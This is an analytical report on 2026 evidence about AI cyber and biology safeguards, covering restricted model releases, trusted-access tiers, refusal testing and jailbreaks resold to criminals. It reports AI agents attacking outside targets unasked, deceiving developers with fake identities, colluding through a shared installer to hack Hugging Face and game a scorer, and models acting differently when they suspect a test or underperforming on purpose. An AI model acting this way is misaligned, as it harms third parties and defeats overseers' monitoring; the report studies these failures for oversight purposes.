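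The evidence on unrequested attacks is less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and created fake identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

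Astra's written reasoning often included the possibility that the setting was simulated, so the model might behave differently in a real one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days of access to a near-final version and found the same problem. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

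### Argon's thirteen days

Google's limit is harder to assess. On 30 September the company said it would withhold its most powerful model from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reports that trusted cyber defenders got access first and that paying developers and AI Ultra subscribers were next, with no date for a general launch.

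Google DeepMind's safety framework sets "critical capability levels" for severe risks. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels, which trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level (frontierrisk, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). It is unclear whether Argon had reached either kind of level or Google was just being careful. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's evidence about Astra with a written threshold, but they can't make the same comparison for Argon.

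Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced on 13 October that the model was available to everyone. In the Gemini app, this meant subscribers to two paid plans, according to Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). The launch results it lists, such as first place on an index of performance in finance, coding and law, mostly measure usefulness. They don't show what had changed since 30 September to make a wider release safe.

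Thirteen days is also a short head start for defenders. Anthropic kept models of Mythos Preview's class from the public for nine weeks, and most of the flaws found in that project were still unfixed months later. Argon's first users may have repaired some important software in time. But a company with no safety concern that released a product first to selected partners, then to its best-paying customers and then to other subscribers would follow much the same schedule.

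Google followed the same pattern with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it announced about two weeks after Argon's release and called its strongest model yet. In early November, the US government and some trusted defenders were testing Carbon while Google refined its safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026).

OpenAI said that it would release Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then through its trusted access scheme, but it named no date or test result that would open them to more people. The system card's change log, whose last entry is from 29 September, records no change to cyber access. OpenAI does not appear to have announced an end to the limit by early December.

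### Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and the vetting behind them

In August, OpenAI split Daybreak, its trusted access scheme for security work, into two tiers (Poireault, 2026, *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking fixes. It removes the classifiers that screen cyber requests, but the model can still refuse. Daybreak Red is for tasks such as testing whether an exploit works. It adds models that OpenAI trained specially for security work and that refuse much less.

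The table shows the share of requests each model completed. The figures come from OpenAI's system card and, for GPT-5.6 Sol's advanced requests, from Poireault.

| Kind of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a demonstration exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
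| Advanced requests, such as chains of exploits | 1.5% | 2.0% | not given | 3.5% |

With Red access, the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the advanced requests.

The tiers therefore do what OpenAI intended but, as with Anthropic's tiers, much depends on vetting. An impostor in Blue could get a demonstration exploit from Astra about nine times in ten, instead of about once in 40. In Red, little besides monitoring would stop them.

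OpenAI has a parallel scheme for biology, open to eligible life-sciences organisations. Each scheme has its own entry criteria, and OpenAI says users in both are still monitored and still can't get the most dangerous kinds of help. To limit misuse, a fast classifier flags conversations about biology or hacking, and a second model reviews them and blocks answers that break the rules for that user. Accounts that look risky get a stricter version of Astra that refuses most dual-use requests.

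Another system monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. It runs alongside the model and doesn't check each step beforehand, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It is also more limited for some requests made through OpenAI's API, where it can raise an alert but can't link the requests together or pause the work.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that the company checks the security history and ethical record of each applicant to its scheme. Members must use strong login protection, give access only to their own security teams, track what employees do and not resell access. These rules are sensible, but they leave much of the checking of individuals to the member organisations.

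To judge either company's vetting, an outsider would need to know how well it works in practice as well as what the rules are. The most direct test would be to submit false applications and count how many get through, much as red-teamers test classifiers. It would also help to know how many applicants the company rejects, how many people share each organisation's access, and how quickly the company notices and closes a misused account.

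The number of people with access matters because good vetting doesn't prevent accounts from being stolen. Suppose a scheme admits 500 honest organisations with 40 users each, and criminals take over one account in 2,000 each year. That would be ten stolen accounts a year. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its list of threats, so it would be reasonable to ask for a count of them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

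OpenAI prepared Astra's release after an attack by its own agents. In July 2026, it was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model, on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym. It had switched off the production safeguards for the test, and some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared a system for installing software, and one agent began using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents joined and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass an impossible task. On 11 July, about 700 of them began attacking Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.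 According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know the attack was happening.

The attack was partly pointless because the agents had already worked out how to produce the secret text that proved success. They held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, but OpenAI apparently never built such a check.

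OpenAI wrote in its September announcement that, "based on retrospective testing", it believed its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented" the incident. The announcement doesn't describe the test. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) repeats OpenAI's claim without further evidence.

The outside investigation doesn't settle the matter. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts and mostly studied one week in July. Their remit didn't include confirming OpenAI's own claims, and they didn't see its technical report before publication. They relied heavily on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read the transcripts. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting choices, though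 they stood by their conclusions.

In a related experiment it published, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a tempting target in the surrounding system, which an agent could attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better in that situation. But OpenAI ran the test without active safeguards, so the result can't show what the safeguards would have done in July.

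A direct test could start by running the July transcripts through the safeguards as they stood then and noting where each agent would first have been stopped. This takes few resources, but it can't show what an agent would have tried after being blocked. A better test would run the same models again, in the same numbers, with the safeguards on and a harmless copy of Hugging Face as the target. OpenAI could repeat this many times and report in how many runs at least one agent got in.

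A high success rate against single agents would not be enough to support OpenAI's claim, because 700 agents took part. Suppose that one agent getting past the safeguards would have been enough for a break-in. By the calculation used earlier for repeated attempts, safeguards that stop each agent 99% of the time would have only about a 0.1% chance of stopping all 700. The chance rises to about 50% if they stop each agent 99.9% of the time, and to about 93% at 99.99%. The real agents depended on one another, so the chance of preventing a break-in could have been higher, if blocking most of them ended the whole effort, or lower, if one agent shared a way round the block with the rest.

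The claim could also be true for a simpler reason. Every ExploitGym task requires an exploit, and GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards completes only 5% of requests for demonstration exploits. The safeguards would probably have stopped most agents from doing their assigned task, before they had any reason to cheat. In that case, the incident would not have happened because the test could not have been run. OpenAI has to switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, so the claim offers little reassurance about the next such test.

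### Limits that don't bind the company itself

A restricted release controls customers through vetting, account bans and trusted access tiers. These measures would not have stopped the July attack, because the user was OpenAI itself, testing an internal model.

The safeguards hindered the victims, who lacked the attackers' access to OpenAI's models without safeguards. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Poireault that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the incident. He thought Daybreak Blue would fix this.

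OpenAI's framework requires protection during development once a model reaches the Critical level. The company paused some training for two weeks and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. It also encrypted Astra's saved copies, isolated its test systems and began monitoring all of Astra's tool use, including during training and evaluation. New models of this class must also pass behavioural tests before staff can use them widely.

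Monitoring has the most published evidence, and the results are mixed. OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage a copy of the company's systems, for example by disabling monitoring. A specialised monitor with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions caught almost every attempt. The system OpenAI actually uses sometimes failed to give an attempt the top priority needed to alert the security team immediately. Astra's written reasoning also reveals less about misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so monitoring that relies on it may become less reliable as models improve.

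Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies, not only OpenAI, can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. By the day of Argon's public release, Google's Chrome team had spent weeks using it to reorganise part of a codebase of 40 million lines, so they had probably started before the public could use it. This is ordinary product development, but the limit announced in September didn't apply to it.

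Outsiders usually learn how a company uses its models internally only when something goes wrong and the company invites them in. METR has since asked for much more access in such cases, including permission to run every model involved and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. With that access, investigators could have tested OpenAI's claim about its safeguards themselves.

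The evidence supports OpenAI's claim that Astra can break into some well-protected software without human guidance, though "many" is the company's own judgement. The limit on access to Argon was too short, and its basis too unclear, to support a strong claim about danger or protection. OpenAI's claim about the Hugging Face incident is plausible but unverified, and it doesn't show that the company can safely test its models with the safeguards off.

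## SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards on and off

To check OpenAI's claim about the July attack, someone would have to run the same models with their safeguards on and off. SecureBio, the organisation behind BioTIER, made that kind of comparison for biology when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version of the model had almost stopped refusing a high-risk biology task. A test of the finished product would have missed this weakness because OpenAI's classifiers still blocked every request.

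### From first access to launch

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October 2026. SecureBio sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later, and SecureBio published its account on 2 December.

SecureBio therefore raised the problem while OpenAI could still change the model, and had a week to test the result. Outside testers don't always get that chance. AISI, for example, did not finish its check of GPT-5.5.

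### What each configuration isolates

The GPT-6.2 Astra variants SecureBio tested shared one checkpoint, a saved copy of the trained model, but had different safeguards. In the high-risk task, the model works as an agent on a project that could help someone misuse biology.

| Configuration | Model-level refusals | Biology classifiers | Requests refused on the high-risk task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | Removed | Off | 0% |
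| Classifiers off, first version | Present | Off | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | Present | Off | 100% |
| Production safeguards (three variants) | Present | On | 100% |

Comparing the railfree variant with a classifiers-off version shows how much the model's own refusals prevent. Comparing that classifiers-off version with the production variants shows what the classifiers add. Comparing the two classifiers-off versions shows the effect of the changes OpenAI made after SecureBio's first report.

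These comparisons are valid only if the tests are otherwise alike. If the railfree variant had better tools or more time to reason than the production variants, a reader couldn't tell whether the safeguards or those advantages caused the difference in results.

Many published tests cover only one configuration. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability with the cyber safeguards off, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI warned that the results don't reflect performance in public use.

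### The missing refusals

Earlier pre-release OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request on the high-risk task with their classifiers off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only about one in 50. This drop mattered far more because the model could do much of the work. Its railfree variant scored 69.8% on the task, close to the 72.8% scored by GPT-6 Astra's railfree variant.

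In some cases the model replaced the dangerous material in the request with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk, but warns that a user could apply the same help to the original dangerous material. A tester who counted only refusals would record these cases as full compliance, while one who checked only for dangerous material in the answer might record them as safe.

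A simple formula shows why the product's refusal rate didn't reveal the problem. If the classifiers block a share *c* of requests, and the model refuses a share *m* of those that get past them, then

share refused by the product = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − m)

When the classifiers block everything, *c* is 1 and the product refuses 100% of requests, whatever *m* is. If a jailbreak got half of the requests past the classifiers without affecting the model, the product would refuse about 51% of requests with the first version of the model and 100% with the updated one. A real jailbreak might weaken the model's refusals too, so 100% is the best case.

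A developer may also switch classifiers off on purpose. OpenAI does this for hacking requests in Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life sciences model, lists "trust-based access" among the model's safeguards. For a vetted user without classifiers, *c* is 0 and only the model's own refusals can prevent a dangerous answer. SecureBio cites both jailbreaks and trusted access as reasons to keep refusals in the model.

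Many other models may have the same weakness. LatchBio, which tests AI models on biological work, found that most models' refusals came overwhelmingly from separate moderation systems. It described Grok 4.6 as an exception. According to its developer, xAI, Grok often refuses a task because the stated purpose doesn't match the files provided. This is an advantage of model-level refusals, because warning signs that weren't in the original request may appear while an agent is working.

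OpenAI supplied the updated version within a week of the preliminary findings. Such a quick repair could be narrow, teaching the model to refuse requests that look like the test but not other requests for similar help. SecureBio's general rules reduce this risk by keeping some tasks private, giving developers only summary scores and forbidding them to train on its tests. A repair could also be too broad and make the model refuse harmless related requests, which a refusal rate on a dangerous task can't show.

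### Scores that leave out refusals

SecureBio also asked difficult questions from biological research and laboratory work. Its scores on these are "refusal-corrected", meaning that they exclude the questions a model refused:

refusal-corrected score = correct answers ÷ questions answered

This measures what the model knows. Dividing the correct answers by all the questions asked shows what users get. The table gives invented results for three public products on a 100-question test.

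| Product | Refused | Correct | Wrong | Refusal-corrected score | Correct answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 4 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 70 | 30% | 30 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

Product A runs on a much more capable model than product B, but an attacker would get more help from B. Product C has no refusal-corrected score because it answered nothing. Although the public version gives no answers, a railfree version of its model might score 80%.

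The correction can also mislead if the refused questions are harder than the rest. Suppose a model would get 45 of 50 easy questions right and 15 of 50 hard ones, or 60% overall. If it refuses 40 of the hard questions and gets three of the other ten right, its refusal-corrected score rises to 80% (48 correct answers out of 60). In an earlier assessment, SecureBio corrected for refusals, but there were so many that they limited further analysis. A railfree variant largely avoids these problems because it seldom refuses.

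On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory work, the first classifiers-off version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, compared with an average of 21.6% for experts. The four variants that SecureBio plotted scored between about 59% and 62%, which gives no sign that refusals distorted the result much. GPT-6.2 Astra did about three percentage points better than GPT-6 Astra on this test, but worse on two other tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra showed no clear jump in biological ability.

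A high score doesn't show that a person could use the model's help. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the model's railfree variant beat every earlier model on an agentic biology task. The method the variant found worked against some systems, but would have been inconvenient for a malicious person to use in practice.

### Hazardous and harmless questions together

SecureBio also ran BioTIER on GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio now repeats the benchmark regularly on public models. The results for two of them show why testers should report refusals of hazardous questions together with answers to harmless ones. The figures in the table come from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

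| Model | Date in 2026 | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 November | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early November | About 80% | 97–99% |

Seeing how the models changed requires looking at both their refusals and their answers to harmless questions. Opus 5.5's refusals showed no change, but it went from answering the equivalent of 54 of the 144 harmless questions to answering 82. Anthropic said that it had been reducing false positives. Grok 4.7 was nearly perfect on the harmless questions, but it also went from answering the equivalent of 46 of the 398 hazardous ones to answering about 80.

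In November, Opus 5.5 was safer and Grok 4.7 was more useful to a biology student. Which model struck the better balance depends on how much harm an extra hazardous answer does compared with an extra refusal. The harmless set deliberately includes questions close to the boundary, so 56.7% doesn't mean Opus 5.5 refused almost half of ordinary biology questions.

Stricter refusals don't always make a model less useful. Between SecureBio's first two runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing many more hazardous questions but still answered as many harmless ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* says that defining the line between dangerous and harmless knowledge more clearly could reduce the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

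Marshall and colleagues think that models should refuse 249 of the 398 questions in the hazardous set for nearly everyone, but answer the other 149 for verified researchers. A trusted access version that followed this policy perfectly would refuse only 63% of the set. That rate would look poor for a public product, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret unless the tester states which users the configuration is for.

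### AEF-1 and the tester's independence

SecureBio belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, and helped write its standard, AEF-1. The table shows how SecureBio commits to meeting each of the standard's five main parts.

| Part of AEF-1 | SecureBio's commitments |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Test versions close to the released product, request versions without safeguards, and state publicly if access was inadequate |
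| Few conflicts of interest | Disclose any funding, refuse money that depends on the results, and give developers no control over the work |
| Freedom of analysis | Choose the methods and control the interpretation and writing of public reports |
| Transparent methods and results | Report the tests, settings, results, configurations and period of access |
| Protection of sensitive information | Withhold hazardous details and protected intellectual property, and state whether this affects the conclusions |

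Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but SecureBio doesn't let them remove results to hide poor performance. This puts SecureBio in a stronger position than the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack were in.

SecureBio says it aimed to follow the AEF-1 standard when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra and that it kept control of its methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability. SecureBio's technical report includes a review of the assessment against AEF-1. SecureBio did the review itself, so it is a disclosure and not an independent audit, but readers can still use it to compare the listed configurations and dates with the conclusions.

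It is hard for outsiders to tell whether money influences SecureBio's findings. SecureBio accepts payment from some companies to cover testing costs and takes none for other work. Both early access and payment, even payment that doesn't depend on the results, could make an evaluator want to be invited back. In this case, SecureBio published an unflattering finding about a company whose cooperation it needs for future tests.

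### What the assessment leaves open

The benchmarks use fixed tasks and questions, so unlike AISI's tests, they don't measure how long an expert who changes tactics after each refusal would need to get past the safeguards. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the variants by hand, which can reveal problems that a fixed list misses. SecureBio plans to test resistance to jailbreaks in future versions of BioTIER. By the calculation used earlier for tests with no failures, even 100 refusals out of 100 would be compatible with a failure rate of about 3%.

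BioTIER tests direct requests for information, but an agent may encounter a hazard partway through a task that looks routine. Marshall and colleagues point to another benchmark, BioSecBench-Refusal, which includes 46 tasks with a concealed hazard and 61 routine ones. A model could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other.

SecureBio also had only 18 days between first access and its final report, and seven days with the updated versions. That was enough time to repeat a prepared test, but left little time to investigate why the refusals disappeared. OpenAI might not have finished training the first version to refuse, or later training might have weakened existing refusals. If later training was the cause, it could do so again, and OpenAI would need to repeat the classifiers-off test on every new version.

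OpenAI also chose and supplied the variants. SecureBio could observe how each one behaved, but it relied on OpenAI's assurance that customers would get the same safeguards. Outsiders can partly check this after release by repeating the tests through an ordinary account. They can't test the classifiers-off version that way, and that is the version in which SecureBio found the problem.

GPT-6.2 Astra may not have a single public configuration to test. If OpenAI makes the model stricter for accounts that look risky, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, an account that sends hundreds of hazardous questions might soon be treated more strictly than a new customer's account. A tester would then have to report whether the account had been flagged.

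### When a model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. One concern is that models now often recognise or suspect that they are being tested, as the pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did in AISI's behavioural tests.

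A model might refuse more often when it detects signs of a test than it does in ordinary use. Suppose it refuses 99% of hazardous requests that look like test questions but only 90% of those that look like normal work. A benchmark full of obvious test questions would then understate the share of hazardous requests it answers in ordinary use by a factor of ten. The error could also go the other way, if the model answers more test questions because answering them appears harmless. A model might also deliberately do badly on a capability test, which would make its railfree score too low.

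Counting how often models suspect a test isn't enough to estimate this error. The blogger cheema (2026) makes this point about Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from one set of audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. A tester could make the same hazardous requests in an obvious test and in a realistic setting, then compare the refusal rates.

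The updated version's 100% refusal rate without classifiers is more vulnerable to this problem than the classifiers' blocks are, because it depends on the model's own decision to refuse. The classifiers are separate systems, so their blocks don't depend on whether GPT-6.2 Astra believes it is in a test.

The first version's 2.1% is still a warning even if the model thought the task was artificial. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a model that attacked real people during an AISI test and often gave invalid reasons for believing the people were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They studied unrequested attacks, but the same caution makes sense for dangerous requests that a model should refuse.

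SecureBio's evidence supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra's launch candidates refused this high-risk task with and without classifiers, and that an early version would have relied almost entirely on the classifiers. It doesn't show how long the classifiers or the model's own refusals would withstand a skilled attacker, or whether the repaired refusals extend to other dangerous tasks.

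## Misuse after release: resold access to Grok and Claude

Tests before release can only estimate how well a safeguard will hold up against people who want to misuse the model. After release, some of those people leave evidence of what they did. In the summer of 2026, two security companies described services that sold hacking help and apparently ran on jailbroken versions of Grok and Claude.

### Kriminal and the model behind it

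Kriminal is a chatbot for criminals that anyone can find through Google. It is advertised as unfiltered, and paid plans cost $12.99 to $99 a month. Its features include writing exploits, compiling dossiers on people and tracing cryptocurrency payments. Its operators denied on a cybercrime network that it was a jailbreak of another company's model.

ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* gives two kinds of evidence that Kriminal's chatbot ran on xAI's Grok. The code that Kriminal's website sends to visitors' browsers listed Grok as the main model for all conversations. It also listed the operators' suppliers, with links to the pages where the operators top up their accounts. When the researchers asked the chatbot which model it was, it answered Grok 4.

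A chatbot's answer about itself is weak evidence because its operators can make it say anything. But these operators were hiding their supplier, so they had no obvious reason to make it give this answer. The version is less clear, since the code listed Grok 3 models. Either version would be older than Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI jailbroke at an estimated cost of less than $300.

The code also listed Claude for analysing long documents, at 15 cents a message compared with 10 cents for Grok. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) points out that only the code supports the link to Claude. The code doesn't show how the operators got access to Claude, and the chatbot didn't confirm the link.

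Kriminal, not xAI, made the "no-jailbreak claims" in SecureWorld's headline. xAI's usage policy bans customers from jailbreaking and from reselling Grok's answers, but xAI does not claim there that its safeguards will work. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reported on 19 August that neither xAI nor Anthropic had said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts behind the service.

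ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only part of the operation. The payment company, for example, sees a payment but not what it was for. xAI has less of an excuse than the other suppliers because, as Grok's developer, it receives the requests themselves.

The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a jailbroken version of Grok that a seller posted on a crime forum in February 2025. Johnson, a reporter at CyberScoop, put the price of such tools at around €550 a year. xAI did not reply to Johnson. Kriminal's cheapest paid plan costs about $156 a year but allows only about 200 messages a month.

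### A hacking tool that advertised Claude

The second seller, a Russian speaker known as Trim, started by posting a free guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus on a Russian-language crime forum, according to Maor (2026) in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*. Maor dates the post to 13 March, but Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, dates it to 31 March.

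On 21 June Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a tool that scans websites for vulnerabilities and supposedly delivers a report in under ten minutes. Trim said that Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the most serious vulnerabilities and that another model, GLM-5, wrote the reports on exploiting them. Fourteen conventional scanning tools did the remaining work.

Trim also claimed to have adapted the tool's instructions for Opus from a leaked Claude Fable 5 system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. Maor, of the security company Cato Networks, calls this a significant escalation, but a copy of the instructions doesn't give anyone Fable's abilities. When Trim announced the tool, Fable was still offline after the government's order, so the tool can't have been running on it.

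All of this comes from Trim's own posts. Maor doesn't report testing the tool or examining its code, so the evidence linking it to Claude is weaker than the evidence linking Kriminal to Grok. Some sellers lie about which model they use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but sent requests to a different model and stole customers' login details. Anthropic also found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, had passed customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's.

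Trim told readers where to buy a key to Claude for $4 on the grey market. Neither Maor nor Mascellino reports a response from Anthropic.

### What a resold jailbreak proves

The Kriminal case shows that Grok's safeguards failed for at least some requests, and that many people could afford the resold access. Trim's case would show the same for Claude if the posts are accurate.

Resale also makes risk estimates less reliable if they depend on how long each attacker needs to find a jailbreak, because a seller can find one and spread the cost over all the customers. If a jailbreak cost $300 to develop and Kriminal's claimed 2,300 active users split the cost equally, each would pay about 13 cents.

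Neither case shows that customers reached the most dangerous capabilities. ThreatDown doesn't report testing whether Kriminal's exploits worked. Opus 4.8 is much less capable at hacking than the model behind Fable. It also lacks Fable's stronger filters, so a jailbreak of Opus 4.8 doesn't show whether those filters can be bypassed.

The severity of either bypass depends partly on what buyers could have done without it, and they had many alternatives. SiliconANGLE reports that ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face whose publishers labelled them "uncensored" or similar. People downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. Kriminal's customers may therefore have been paying mainly for convenience.

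Kriminal was also small by its own figures. It claimed about 18,400 messages in total, or eight per active user. At ten cents per message, that would bring in $1,840. Nobody has verified these numbers, but a seller is more likely to exaggerate than understate them.

Trim's guide even contains some evidence that Claude's safeguards worked, because it recommended other models for requests that Claude kept refusing.

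### What Anthropic saw on its own service

An AI company can see much more of the misuse of its models than an outsider who finds an advertisement. Anthropic's report covers operations that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, some of which did serious damage. One French-speaking hacker used Claude against 42 targets, including political parties and media organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them. A Chinese-speaking group set up an automated search that found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month.

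These cases are stronger evidence of failed safeguards than either sales pitch, because Anthropic could see the work and some of its results. Anthropic admits that its safeguards performed unevenly. In one case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but still helped the same user build spying software.

All the hacking cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, as one would expect if their safeguards worked. But Fable was available for only about nine of the roughly 39 weeks the report covers, and Anthropic can't count misuse it didn't detect.

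A case from biology is better evidence that filters can limit harm. A researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude spent weeks using it to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the company judged that these models gave mostly clerical help.

In another case, a reseller served more than a dozen customers through one account. One customer used the more capable Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The classifiers didn't block the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

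Anthropic concluded that it could offer its most advanced biological capabilities safely only through trusted access. Resellers could undermine trusted access too if they obtained a vetted account.

### Why a ban count says so little

Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | Anthropic (2025) |
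| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | Anthropic (2025) |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | Anthropic (2026) |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | Anthropic (2026) |

The nearly eightfold rise in 2026 could mean that misuse grew, that Anthropic got better at catching it, or that Claude had more users. Anthropic may also have changed what it counts. In 2025, its description of enforcement mentioned only the usage policy, but by January 2026 it also covered breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries. The total could therefore include people in those countries who only wanted help with homework.

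Even with fixed rules, the count combines several unknowns:

bans = misused accounts × share caught + mistaken bans

The table shows three invented companies that make no mistaken bans.

| Company | Misused accounts | Share caught | Time until ban | Bans | Accounts never caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 90% | 1 day | 900 | 100 |
| B | 9,000 | 10% | 1 day | 900 | 8,100 |
| C | 1,000 | 90% | 30 days | 900 | 100 |

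All three companies would report 900 bans, but company B misses most of the misuse, and company C lets each attacker operate for a month before it acts. In one case in Anthropic's report, attackers took about three hours to go from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems.

The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of attackers. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fake accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Another service gave virologists covert access to Claude, and its operator returned within days of a ban. Other attackers used stolen keys, so their activity appeared under innocent customers' names. One hacking campaign ran for a month entirely on such keys.

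A banned user may also switch to a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some groups use different AI models at different stages of their work.

Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, out of 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. This doesn't show how many bans were mistaken, because some people banned by mistake may not have appealed, and some users banned correctly may have.

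Companies nevertheless cite these counts as evidence of enforcement. In July, xAI sued a Grok user it accused of making sexual deepfakes of adults and children. InternetUA's *xAI вперше подала до суду на користувача Grok* (2026) reports that the complaint cited 52,222 accounts suspended in 2026. xAI was also facing lawsuits that blamed the company, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*, so it had a reason to present its enforcement as strict. xAI's count is far lower than Anthropic's, but that could reflect less misuse, weaker monitoring or a narrower definition.

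The complaint also said that xAI's reports to a US child-protection centre contributed to at least 244 arrests. The arrest count is more useful than the number of suspensions because it measures a result outside the company, but it is not evidence about hacking or biology.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports that 67.3% of those accounts used AI to prepare attacks. But Anthropic chose accounts whose activity it understood in detail, so the percentage may not apply to attackers who hid their work better or were never caught.

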